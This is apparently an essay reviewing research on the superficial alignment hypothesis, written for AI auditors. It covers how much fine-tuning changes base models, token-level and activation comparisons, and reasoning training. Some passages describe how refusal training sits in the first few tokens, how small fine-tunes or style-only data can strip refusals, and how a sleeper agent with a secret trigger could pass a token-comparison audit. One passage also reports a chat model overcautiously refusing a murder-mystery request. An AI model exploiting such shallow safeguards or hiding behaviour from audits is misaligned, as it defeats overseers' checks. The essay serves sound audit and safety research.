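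To separate format from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall. They conclude that the hypothesis is an over-simplification at best, but leave open whether the models were gaining new reasoning ability or learning to apply their existing ability more reliably.

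Their test of new knowledge challenges the hypothesis more directly. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends and wrote two questions about each. One asked about the event directly, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other needed a further step, such as who that artist's father was. They had already fine-tuned one copy of the model on multi-step questions, and they then trained it on the events and the direct questions. Its accuracy on the two-step questions, which were not in the training data, rose from 27% to 55%. The accuracy of a copy without the earlier multi-step training rose from 12% to 37%.

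Fine-tuning can add facts, and a model can reason with them, though not very reliably. Zhou and colleagues wrote that models learn "almost entirely" from pretraining, and learning a hundred news items hardly contradicts that. But these exceptions matter more to an auditor than the average case, because the added facts could be about something dangerous.

### Reasoning from a few hundred examples

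In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended LIMA's argument from style to reasoning. They fine-tuned a model on 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions. It scored 57.1% on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, while earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data had scored 6.5%. The researchers propose that if a model acquired the necessary knowledge in pretraining, a few well-chosen solutions can show it how to use that knowledge in long chains of reasoning.

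*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples matched the reasoning performance of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and argues that the examples taught the model only to format reasoning it could already do. It adds that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that a model never acquired in pretraining. This is close to true by definition, since eliciting a capability means bringing out one that is already there. An auditor also needs to know whether post-training can do something other than elicit, and the news experiment suggests that it can, at least for facts.

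Other researchers have found that more data keeps helping. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 to 500,000 solutions from a stronger reasoning model. Performance on mathematics and general science improved steadily as they added data, even when they chose the examples at random. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that scores on many benchmarks were still rising at about a million examples. A later survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), nevertheless concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than its quantity, and that adding data sometimes makes a model worse.

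These findings are easier to reconcile because the number of examples is a poor measure of how much information and training went into a model. Ye and colleagues used some of the strongest reasoning models of the time to select the 817 problems that were hard enough from tens of millions, so much of the work and information went into the selection. The number of passes over the data also matters. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for a fixed number of training updates, many passes over a small dataset work substantially better than one pass over a larger one. Zhou and colleagues selected the final version of LIMA after it had trained on each of its 1,000 examples between five and ten times.

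The experiments also use different base models. Ye and colleagues say that their method became possible only after developers had put far more mathematics into pretraining. A recent base model may already have trained on worked-out reasoning, as Olmo 3 did, so a small fine-tuning set needs to add less.

### Measuring the change in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure bits of information instead of examples. They define a task *T* as a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring outputs. For GSM8K, the inputs are mathematics problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The *task complexity* at a performance level δ is the length of the shortest program *P* that scores at least δ:

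C(*T*, δ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ δ }.

For grade-school mathematics at 90% accuracy, such a program would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. The next step is to let the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

C(*T*, δ | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P* with access to θ) ≥ δ }.

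The difference between the two lengths is how much information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that for many useful tasks the first length is large and the second is small.

Nobody can compute these minimum lengths in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues search for short programs. The length of each program they find is an upper limit on the true minimum. They build the programs from training data, adapters or prompts, which supporters of the hypothesis had treated as separate kinds of evidence.

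To turn training data into a program, they compress the examples with the model itself. A token the model gives probability *q* takes about −log₂ *q* bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10. Text the model predicts well therefore adds little to the program's length. When the program runs, it decompresses the examples, fine-tunes the model on them and answers the test questions.

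An adapter is an add-on of the kind that LoRA learns. In the simplest version, the program stores each adapter weight as 16 bits and adds the weights to the model. The program stores a prompt in compressed form, as it does training examples, and places it before every question. The program's length always includes its Python script, but not the software libraries the script calls or the computation used to find the program.

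None of the three base models tested solved more than 29.6% of the GSM8K problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The program is about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, and the script takes up a good part of it. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. Following precise instructions, such as to avoid commas, took longer programs. The models reached their best performance at a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

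The last few points of performance could require a far longer program. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 50 billion bits, roughly enough to replace all the model's weights at 16 bits each.

Post-training greatly reduced these program lengths. For the base version of Olmo 3 7B, reaching the best performance took a program of about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on instruction following. For the post-trained version, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped. The length fell at least 500-fold on GSM8K and 2,500-fold on instruction following. Some of this drop may come from direct practice, because the developers had included training data for both benchmarks in post-training.

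#### Their reply to Raghavendra

Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that a few examples rarely bring a model to its best performance, but deny that this refutes the hypothesis. In their definition, the length of the program depends on the performance level δ, and a very high level may require any amount of information. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a typical photograph in an image dataset, raised Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K. That program was about 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%, and even their longest programs did not do much better. A power law like Raghavendra's is compatible with this pattern, in which the first gains require little information and later ones require more and more.

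This is a good answer to the objection about scaling, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say there is no principled way to decide how short a program must be, or how high it must score, to count as superficial, and they don't choose a threshold. Without one, supporters can cite the 545 bytes as evidence for the hypothesis and critics can cite the 50 billion bits as evidence against it.

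The reply also does not address the news experiment. A hundred news items would fit into a few kilobytes of compressed text, so a program that added them would count as short. The new form of the hypothesis could therefore hold even though the model had learned facts absent from its pretraining data.

### How much a small change can do

A useful update can be even smaller than 545 bytes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model with 7.6 billion weights, allowing only 13 numbers (26 bytes) to change. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised accuracy to only 83%. They suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

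The result needs some caution because the model had already been through post-training and may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models responded less to such small updates. Morris and colleagues also list a GSM8K score of 88.2%, taken from other researchers, for the same model before this training, so the gain depends a good deal on the testing method. But the pattern held on harder material. Across six mathematics tests, training 196 numbers achieved 87% of the average gain from training all 7.6 billion weights.

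As with the toy model's weight changes, an auditor could not interpret those 13 numbers by themselves. Each number sets the strength of a fixed random pattern of changes to several of the model's weight matrices, and the effect of those changes depends on the weights already there. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs also rely on a whole pretrained model, but the programs' measured lengths don't include it.

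These results undermine premise 3, that a small change has small consequences. If a few hundred bytes can take a model from failing most problems in a mathematics test to solving nearly three quarters, the size of a change is not a useful limit on how much it can affect what the model does. The experiments used harmless tasks, and dangerous ones may need longer programs. But the method doesn't depend on the task being harmless, and the earlier finding that ten adversarial examples can remove a model's refusals suggests that some harmful changes also need little data.

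The amount of data used in post-training doesn't show whether the resulting change is good or bad. If someone replaced LIMA's 13 refusals with 13 helpful answers to malicious requests, the dataset would still contain 1,000 examples in the same friendly style, and crowd workers might rate the model's answers to ordinary prompts about the same. Both versions would look equally data-efficient, although one would be much more dangerous.

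Even accurate training data can have mixed effects. In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a fine-tuning set to teach a model to tell human writing from AI writing. The model's judgements improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages they became inverted, and it tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI-written than the AI's own. Checking the 2,000 labels for mistakes would not have revealed this problem, because they were all correct.

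Task complexity could still be useful to auditors if they apply it to dangerous tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using it to judge the release of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, by estimating how much easier the weights make it to reach a given level of performance on an unsafe task. Finding a short program that turns a base model into a capable assistant for weapons work would be strong evidence of danger, but failing to find one would be much weaker evidence of safety, because the method gives only upper limits on task complexity and someone else might find a shorter program.

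## How far chat models' next-token choices differ from their base models'

Experiments with small datasets show how little it can take to turn a base model into an assistant, but they don't show what a developer's full post-training changed in a particular chat model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing chat models with their base models one token at a time. Each chat model and its base model preferred the same token at most positions, which they took as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

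### Ranking the chat model's tokens

The method works as follows:

1. The chat model answers a prompt, always choosing its most probable next token. This is called greedy decoding.
2. At each position, the base model receives the prompt and everything the chat model has written so far.
3. The researchers rank all possible next tokens by their probability under the base model and look up the rank of the token the chat model chose.
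4. If that token ranks first, the position is *unshifted*. If it ranks second or third, the position is *marginal*. If it ranks lower, the position is *shifted*.

For example, when a user asked for the smallest breed of dog, "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about the breed's size were at unshifted positions. The base model could also give the answer by itself after the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

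Lin and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,000 prompts. For Llama 2 7B and its official chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 7.8% were shifted, meaning that the chat model's token was not among the base model's top three. The shifted share was 4.8% for Vicuna, which was fine-tuned from the same base by imitation alone, and 5.2% for Mistral 7B Instruct. Lin and colleagues summarise the range as 5–7%.

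At the Llama rates, an answer of 200 tokens would have about 155 unshifted positions, 29 marginal ones and 16 shifted ones. Shifts would be more common near the start, because the two models' predictions grew closer as answers went on. Many of the shifted tokens would be words that give an answer its tone and structure, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and others would be words like "cannot" and "sorry".

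*The Imitation Game* (2026) and *Sparse but Critical* (2026) have since applied similar comparisons to models trained to reason.

### A prompt in place of training

If post-training mostly teaches a model how to open and organise its answers, a good prompt should have much the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt, without changing the base model's weights. The prompt gives rules for a helpful and harmless assistant, then three questions with carefully written answers. One answer lists types of renewable energy, another advises a detective on lawful interrogation, and the third declines to help someone torture a friend who stole money.

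GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, and ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to 200 malicious ones. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the official chat version's 4.47. Mistral 7B with URIAL beat its official fine-tuned version by 4.63 to 4.44, and Llama 2 70B with URIAL beat its chat version by 4.74 to 4.67. Human annotators also compared the answers within each of these last two pairs and judged more than 70% of the comparisons to be ties.

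The prompt also greatly affected safety. Llama 2 7B's safety score rose from 1.57 with the bare template to 4.29 with three examples and 4.97 with eight, though its helpfulness fell slightly with the longer prompt. The base model evidently had some ability to refuse that the bare template did not bring out.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested URIAL on more base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), using a standard test with two-turn conversations. The official post-trained version had the higher average score in all nine pairs. The gap was very small for Llama 2 70B, which Lin and colleagues had also tested, but large for some stronger models. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 out of 10 with URIAL, while the released GPT-4 scored 8.99. Most of that gap came from the second turn, where the scores were 5.04 and 9.03. This may be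 partly because URIAL's prompt contains no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to each example in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

Zhao and colleagues also found that URIAL owed much of its success to the way Lin and colleagues sampled text. With the same settings, including greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, one Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples, and URIAL raised the score only to 7.00. When Zhao and colleagues made the sampling more random, the base model did much worse, while its fine-tuned version did about as well as before. Post-training had therefore made the model more reliable under random sampling, a difference that greedy decoding mostly hides.

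### What the ranking leaves out

Token ranks do not measure this same change. Suppose the base model gives its most likely token a probability of 30%, and post-training raises this to 99%. The position counts as unshifted, although the KL divergence from the chat model to the base is about 1.1. If the base model instead splits its probability among four tokens as 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%, and post-training reverses their order, the position counts as shifted even though the KL divergence is only 0.016.

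Changes of the first kind are common. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how many plausible next tokens a model has, on average, at each step. They call this the branching factor, and define it as

*B* = exp(*H* / *N*),

where *H* is the entropy (the total uncertainty) of the model's answers and *N* is their length in tokens. A model that always chose evenly among five tokens would have a branching factor of 5. In the Llama models they tested, post-training typically cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer it sometimes fell from about 12 to 1.2.

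Yang and colleagues nevertheless suspect the change is fairly superficial. Giving a base model a short chat-style opening also narrowed its choices, so the predictable answers may already have been available in the base model. But an auditor can't assume every change in probability is harmless. If post-training raised the probability of a dangerous opening from 0.01% to 1%, greedy decoding would never produce it, but about one in 100 sampled answers would start with it.

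A more basic limitation is that the base model never writes the answer itself. In the 200-token example, its first choice differs from the chat model's at about 45 positions, or roughly one in every four or five, so on its own it would probably have produced a different answer within the first few words. After each disagreement, however, the method continues from the chat model's token. The 77.7% figure therefore measures how well the base model predicts each next token of an assistant's existing answer, which is easier than producing one.

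If a base model predicts the chat model's next token in a simple factual statement, that is decent evidence that it has learned the fact. For example, a model can hardly rank "Chihuahua" first after "The smallest breed is the" without having learned something about dogs. But a chat model might work out a difficult step in a dangerous procedure from which the remaining steps follow easily. Given that step in the prefix, the base model might predict the rest well, even if it could never have found the step itself. Nearly every position would then be unshifted, and the comparison would miss a new capability.

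The prefix also makes it harder to interpret why shifts fade later in a response. Yang and colleagues found that, across tasks, models tend to become more predictable as they write, largely because they condition on their own earlier text. This effect was distinct from that of post-training. Some of the later agreement between base and chat models may therefore occur just because a long prefix leaves both with fewer plausible continuations.

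The two models also received slightly different inputs. Lin and colleagues gave each chat model its official template, which for Llama 2 includes a system prompt with general instructions, and gave the base model a plainer one. Some shifts could therefore have come from the templates rather than the weights. The marker that ends an answer is among the frequently shifted tokens in all three model pairs, perhaps because the base model's template led it to end answers differently.

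The choice of prompts matters even more. The reported shares are averages over 1,000 prompts, of which 200 were malicious and the rest were ordinary requests. None was designed to set off a hidden behaviour, so a sleeper agent that misbehaved only after a secret trigger could have responded normally to all of them.

#### When style includes safety

Lin and colleagues count safety disclaimers among the stylistic tokens. This is reasonable for studying where a model learned its facts, but an auditor wants to know whether the model will refuse a harmful request. If a refusal and a compliant answer diverge at the first token, and the base model readily continues the refusal once it has begun, a 200-token refusal could have 199 unshifted positions. The one shifted position would be only 0.5% of the answer, but it would determine nearly everything the auditor cared about.

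A few tokens can also change the content of an answer. Mistral 7B Instruct wrongly answered no when asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the base model with URIAL correctly answered that the company was now called Meta. Lin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can make a model lose knowledge from pretraining. They also found that the 70B Llama 2 chat model refused to propose a twist for a murder mystery, apparently because the request mentioned murder.

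Even changes in style can affect safety. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, fine-tuned a chat model on 1,000 examples unrelated to safety. When the examples all asked for a particular format, such as a list or a poem, the model became more likely to comply with harmful requests for that format. An auditor who saw only that the new model produced more lists would have had little reason to worry. Xiao and colleagues largely prevented the problem by adding a small number of safety examples in the same styles.

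### Refusals in the first few tokens

The fading of these shifts later in a response is more worrying when the request is harmful. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer and measured the KL divergence between chat and base models at every position in the answer. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Post-training had made the chat models unlikely to begin such an answer, but had changed their predictions much less once the answer had begun.

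Starting the answer with a few words of refusal is often enough to keep a base model from answering harmfully. When Qi and colleagues made the base version of Llama 2 7B begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so post-training could get most of the safety benefit by making the model start one. However, a chat model trained this way has little to prevent a harmful answer if its answer begins differently.

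Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example answers rarely start helping with a harmful request and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it seldom produces a bad opening that it could learn to recover from. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes a related mathematical argument that later tokens contribute only small gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights, when the first tokens already make the rest of a refusal highly predictable. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to gradients that concentrate on early tokens, and argues that it affects supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO.

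Developers can train refusals that change token choices further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Average suppression at positions 20–100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment before deciding how to respond. Its divergence from the untrained model is spread across the assessment and peaks near the decision.

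These results are a problem for a delta-only audit because the model that changed less can be the less safe one. An auditor who counted shifted tokens might prefer a model in which refusal training shifted only three tokens to one in which it shifted 50. Comparing the models can still help the auditor decide what to test next if the auditor looks at where the changes are. Qi and colleagues found the weakness this way, by plotting the divergence at each token position in harmful answers.

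### Changing only the output layer

Token comparisons show where two models disagree, but not how deep in the network the disagreement begins. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate shallow changes from deep ones. A language model's output layer multiplies the activations from its inner layers, *h*, by a matrix *W* to give each possible next token a score. Chen and colleagues froze the base model's inner layers and trained only an addition to the output matrix, so that the scores became

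(*W* + Δ*W*) *h*.

They chose Δ*W* to bring the modified model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the chat model's, measured by KL divergence. They counted anything the modified model could now do as superficial. If the training had found the best Δ*W*, anything that only the full chat model could do must have needed changes to the inner layers.

For each model, the table gives percentages for the base, the base with the new output layer, and the official chat version. Lower is better for harmful answers, and higher is better for the other two tests.

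| Model | Answers rated maximally harmful | Grade-school maths correct | Answers true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66 / 0 / 0 | 3.7 / 14.0 / 23.0 | 34 / 66 / 68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 / 0 / 0 | 6.6 / 22.6 / 32.4 | 23 / 55 / 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 92 / 12 / 6 | 22.4 / 27.7 / 44.0 | 33 / 64 / 75 |
| Qwen 3B | 29 / 0 / 0 | 63.8 / 67.0 / 72.3 | 40 / 65 / 74 |

On the two Llama models, the new output layer achieved all of the safety improvement, 58% of the mathematics improvement and 78% of the truthfulness improvement. It achieved less of the mathematics improvement on the other models, about a quarter on Mistral and 38% on Qwen. By contrast, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the LIMA examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 66% to 84%.

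In one of the mathematics problems, the new output layer didn't fix the base model's arithmetic. A customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The base model with the new output layer set out the problem in the chat model's orderly style, but gave the total as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. At the first digit of that total in the chat model's answer, the base model would have written an 8 instead of a 6. A comparison of tokens would count this as one of 15 differences in that answer, most of them changes of wording or layout.

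The safety result is impressive, but the test was easy in two ways. Chen and colleagues trained and tested the output layer on different questions from the same four datasets. They also tested only 100 harmful requests, and finding no maximally harmful answers in a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. None of the four tests measured how often the model refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

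In a further experiment, the researchers learned a similar correction that took only the base model's token scores as input. A correction learned from Llama 2 7B also eliminated maximally harmful answers when applied to the 13B model. Much of what made these models refuse was apparently simple enough to transfer between them.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to calling only these changes superficial, because they see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can read from a model's activations. By their measure, task complexity, training the output layer of Olmo 3 7B on mathematics performed poorly, producing long programs and low accuracy.

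The objection seems right to me as a matter of definition, and a comparison of sizes makes it clearer.

Chen and colleagues' definition of "superficial" allows changes to all of the roughly 131 million weights in Llama 2 7B's output matrix. It would count the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained, which took up only 26 bytes, as deep because they altered the inner layers. The experiment still helps locate a change, but "superficial" here means close to the output, and a change there isn't necessarily small or harmless.

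### Truthfulness and refusal inside the model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, directly compared the inner layers of base and post-trained models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They averaged a model's activations over true statements and subtracted the average over false ones. The difference is a *truthfulness direction* in activation space, along which true and false statements tend to separate.

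This direction changed little in post-training. A classifier built from the base version of Llama 3.1 identified true statements about cities in the chat version's activations with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for one built from the chat version. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also changed the chat model's true-or-false answers about as effectively as adding or subtracting the chat model's own direction.

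Du and colleagues got a different result for refusal. They used harmful and harmless requests to find a *refusal direction* in the same way, and the base model's direction had little in common with the chat model's. Adding the chat model's own direction to its activations made it refuse all of 100 harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. The difference was smaller in a version of Llama whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, where the base model's direction produced refusals 85% of the time. The base model also refused only 21% of harmful requests without any direction added, so its direction may partly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless topics rather than refusal itself.

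Factual knowledge fell in between. Du and colleagues copied activations from one run of a model into another to find where it stored facts, and the locations were almost the same before and after post-training. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and also develops new ones, which an auditor who studied only the base model would miss.

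Chen and colleagues found that a new output layer was enough to make a base model refuse, which shows that a model can refuse using the base model's inner layers. Du and colleagues examined how trained models actually refuse, so both results could hold for the same model, although the two groups mostly studied different ones. An auditor has to vouch for the model as the developer trained it, even if a simpler change would have produced similar answers. After post-training, the auditor can probably reuse a truthfulness classifier built on the base model, but would need to build and test a refusal classifier on the released model.

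## Token shifts after reasoning training and their effect on answers

The chat models that Lin and colleagues studied had learned mainly from example answers and human preferences. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which can multiply their scores on hard mathematics. Even so, in several studies RLVR shifted very few tokens, and fewer than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did. This supports premise 2, that the change stays small under reasoning training. But those few tokens largely determined whether the answers were right, which counts against premise 3, that a small change has small consequences.

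### Imitation shifts more tokens

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the correct final answer. Two others learned by SFT to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The larger model wrote one copy's solutions with its long "thinking" mode on and the other's with it off.

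The copy trained with reinforcement learning stayed much closer to the base model. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, its KL divergence from the base was 0.084, compared with 0.372 for the copy that imitated non-thinking solutions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the two divergences were 0.019 and 0.283.

The reinforcement-learning copy shifted less than the two copies trained by imitation (SFT), and it improved more. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from the base model's 13.0% to 55.7%, compared with 52.0% for the copy that imitated thinking solutions and 16.0% for the copy that imitated non-thinking ones. Both SFT copies also fell from the base model's 69.2% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval to about 42%, while the reinforcement-learning copy scored 70.0%. In one example, Huan and colleagues asked for an email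 telling a boss that the writer was quitting. Only 14 tokens in the reinforcement-learning copy's response had a different rank under the base model, compared with 158 in an SFT copy's response, including many instances of "Wait" and "Hmm".

The likely explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on answers the model generates itself, so it can only encourage tokens that the model already sometimes chooses. SFT trains the model to produce another writer's words, however low their probability was under the model. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, adds a mathematical reason. During training, each token changes the model's scores in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that token. A token with a probability of 99% causes a ninetieth of the change that a token with a probability of 10% does.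 Most tokens in a model's own solution are nearly certain, so training on them changes the model very little. The same factor applies in SFT, but another model's solutions contain more tokens to which the model being trained gives a low probability.

The rare tokens are important to the improvement. When the Qwen team kept a model from sampling tokens in the least likely 5% of its probability mass during reinforcement learning, the trained model did substantially worse.

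The studies therefore compare two sources of text as much as two training methods. SFT on a model's own correct answers might also shift few tokens.

### Where reinforcement learning shifts tokens

The Qwen team's main study, *Sparse but Critical*, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two models, SimpleRL and DAPO, that other developers had trained from it by RLVR. SimpleRL's training recipe keeps the model fairly close to the base, while DAPO's has no penalty for drifting from the base and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Each trained model answered the AIME 2024 problems 32 times, and the team computed the JS divergence between the trained and base models' predictions at every position in those answers. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

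The pattern also appeared on science questions, in a Mistral model, and in a Qwen3-8B model trained for nearly twice as many steps as one of the team's other models. These results don't show whether it holds for much larger training runs.

Even where the divergence was high (above 0.1), training had mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. The trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. For DAPO, only about 5% of these top tokens had a base probability below 1%. Shifts were most common at the start of an answer and became slightly more common again near the end. The token alone was a poor predictor of high divergence. For example, "the" was one of the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but the two models' predictions were close at most of its occurrences.

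These divergences leave out the less likely tokens. The team kept only the top tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. They used the same cut-off when generating answers, so the measure suits that setting, but it could mislead an auditor whose users will run the model differently. Suppose the base model gives its top token a 99% probability and the trained model gives the same token 71%. Only that token passes the cut-off in both models, so the measured divergence is zero, even though the chance of any other token has risen from 1% to 29%. The team repeated the measurement with the full distributions and again found near-zero divergence at the vast majority of positions, so the truncation does not explain the overall result, though it could still hide individual changes.

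For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same base on 42,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from another company. This SFT model had many more high-divergence positions, spread throughout the answer. With equal amounts of data and equal numbers of training steps, SFT also changed the weights about 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did in the 32B model, and 7 times as much in a 7B model.

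Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found much the same in four other pairs of models. They had each base model answer the MATH-500 problems by greedy decoding and checked where the trained model ranked a different token first. This happened at 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, and the trained model's top token there was typically the base model's second-ranked one. The base model was also more uncertain at these positions, with 8 to 13 times as much entropy as elsewhere.

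Akgül and colleagues write that the trained model never preferred a token outside the base model's top five, but in their results they report such tokens at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. The discrepancy hardly affects their argument about mathematics, but it matters more to an auditor because 0.12% is about one token in an 800-token answer, and one token can determine whether a model refuses.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

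Counting shifts does not show whether they matter. To find out, the Qwen team had two models write a single answer together:

1. The base model writes the answer, one token at a time.
2. Before each token, both models compute their predictions. If the JS divergence exceeds a threshold, such as 0.03, the trained model chooses that token instead.
3. The base model then continues from the new text until the next large disagreement.

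In the reverse experiment, the trained model wrote the answers and the base model took over where the two disagreed. The table shows how many tokens had to change for the answers to roughly match the other model's accuracy.

| Trained model and test | Who writes most of the answer | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
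| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |

On AIME 2024, swapping 38 tokens per answer gave the base model the full benefit of SimpleRL training, and swapping 29 removed that benefit from the trained model. On AIME 2025, the mixed answers were slightly better than the trained model's own. Swapping tokens at random positions worked much less well. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the benefit did not depend on one or two decisive words.

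The figure of 38 excludes cases where the trained model took over but picked the same token as the base model. Including those cases brings the total to 75 tokens per answer, or 7.6%. The share also depends on the models and on the rule for choosing positions. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* reports that, across three pairs of models, between 5% and 30% of tokens had to be replaced to match the trained model's accuracy.

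The best rule in that study, which needed about 10%, used the direction of the change as well as its size. For a token *y* that the base model had just chosen, the team computed

Δ log *p* = log *p*′(*y*) − log *p*(*y*),

where *p*′ is the trained model's probability and *p* the base's. A large negative value means that training had discouraged that particular token, and the trained model then replaced it. A divergence has no sign, so it tells an auditor that a prediction changed but not which tokens gained from the change.

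The reverse swaps are more worrying for anyone hoping to audit a model by reading a list of its changed tokens. Swapping in about 30 of the base model's words per answer undid all the training, even though these substitutes were mostly sensible and often close in meaning to the words they replaced. A reviewer comparing each pair would probably have called the differences trivial.

### Whether the base model already had the ability

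The Qwen team concludes that RLVR steers the base model toward lines of reasoning it could already follow. If so, the swaps support the superficial alignment hypothesis, because they show that the base model does nearly all of the reasoning.

Akgül and colleagues had the base model write an answer by greedy decoding, and replaced its token with the trained model's first choice wherever the two differed. In every pair of models, the result matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. The procedure keeps a base model token only when it is also the trained model's first choice, so every token in the answer is the one the trained model would have written. Because the procedure reproduces the trained model's answer, the exact match is not evidence of what the base model could do.

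In another, more informative test, they let the trained model choose the token wherever the base model was uncertain, without checking whether the two models disagreed. This applied to 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. The combination matched the trained model on one model pair, came close on another, and clearly improved on the base model in the other two.

Swaps can also give a base model an ability it lacks. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, used a reasoning model with 8 billion weights to help a base model with 0.6 billion. When the larger model chose about 13% of the tokens, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 13.0% to 52.4%, compared with 43.4% for the small model's own reasoning-trained version. Position also mattered, since letting the large model choose the 4% of tokens where the two models disagreed most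 worked better than letting it choose 25% at random.

The large model mostly took over at points where the answer needed a plan. Words such as "wait" and "let's", which mark planning, made up 1.9% of the tokens in the base model's own answers but a third of the tokens the large model supplied. The small model did most of the routine arithmetic and wrote about 87% of each answer, but much of the skill in those answers came from the large model, which is more than ten times its size. Two models can therefore agree on most tokens and still differ greatly in ability.

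The small number of token swaps does not rule out that the trained model had worked out something the base model could not. Choosing between two tokens at 38 positions can pick out one of 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten such choices could in principle specify it. Nothing suggests that the trained models passed on answers this way, and the gradual improvement suggests that they did not.

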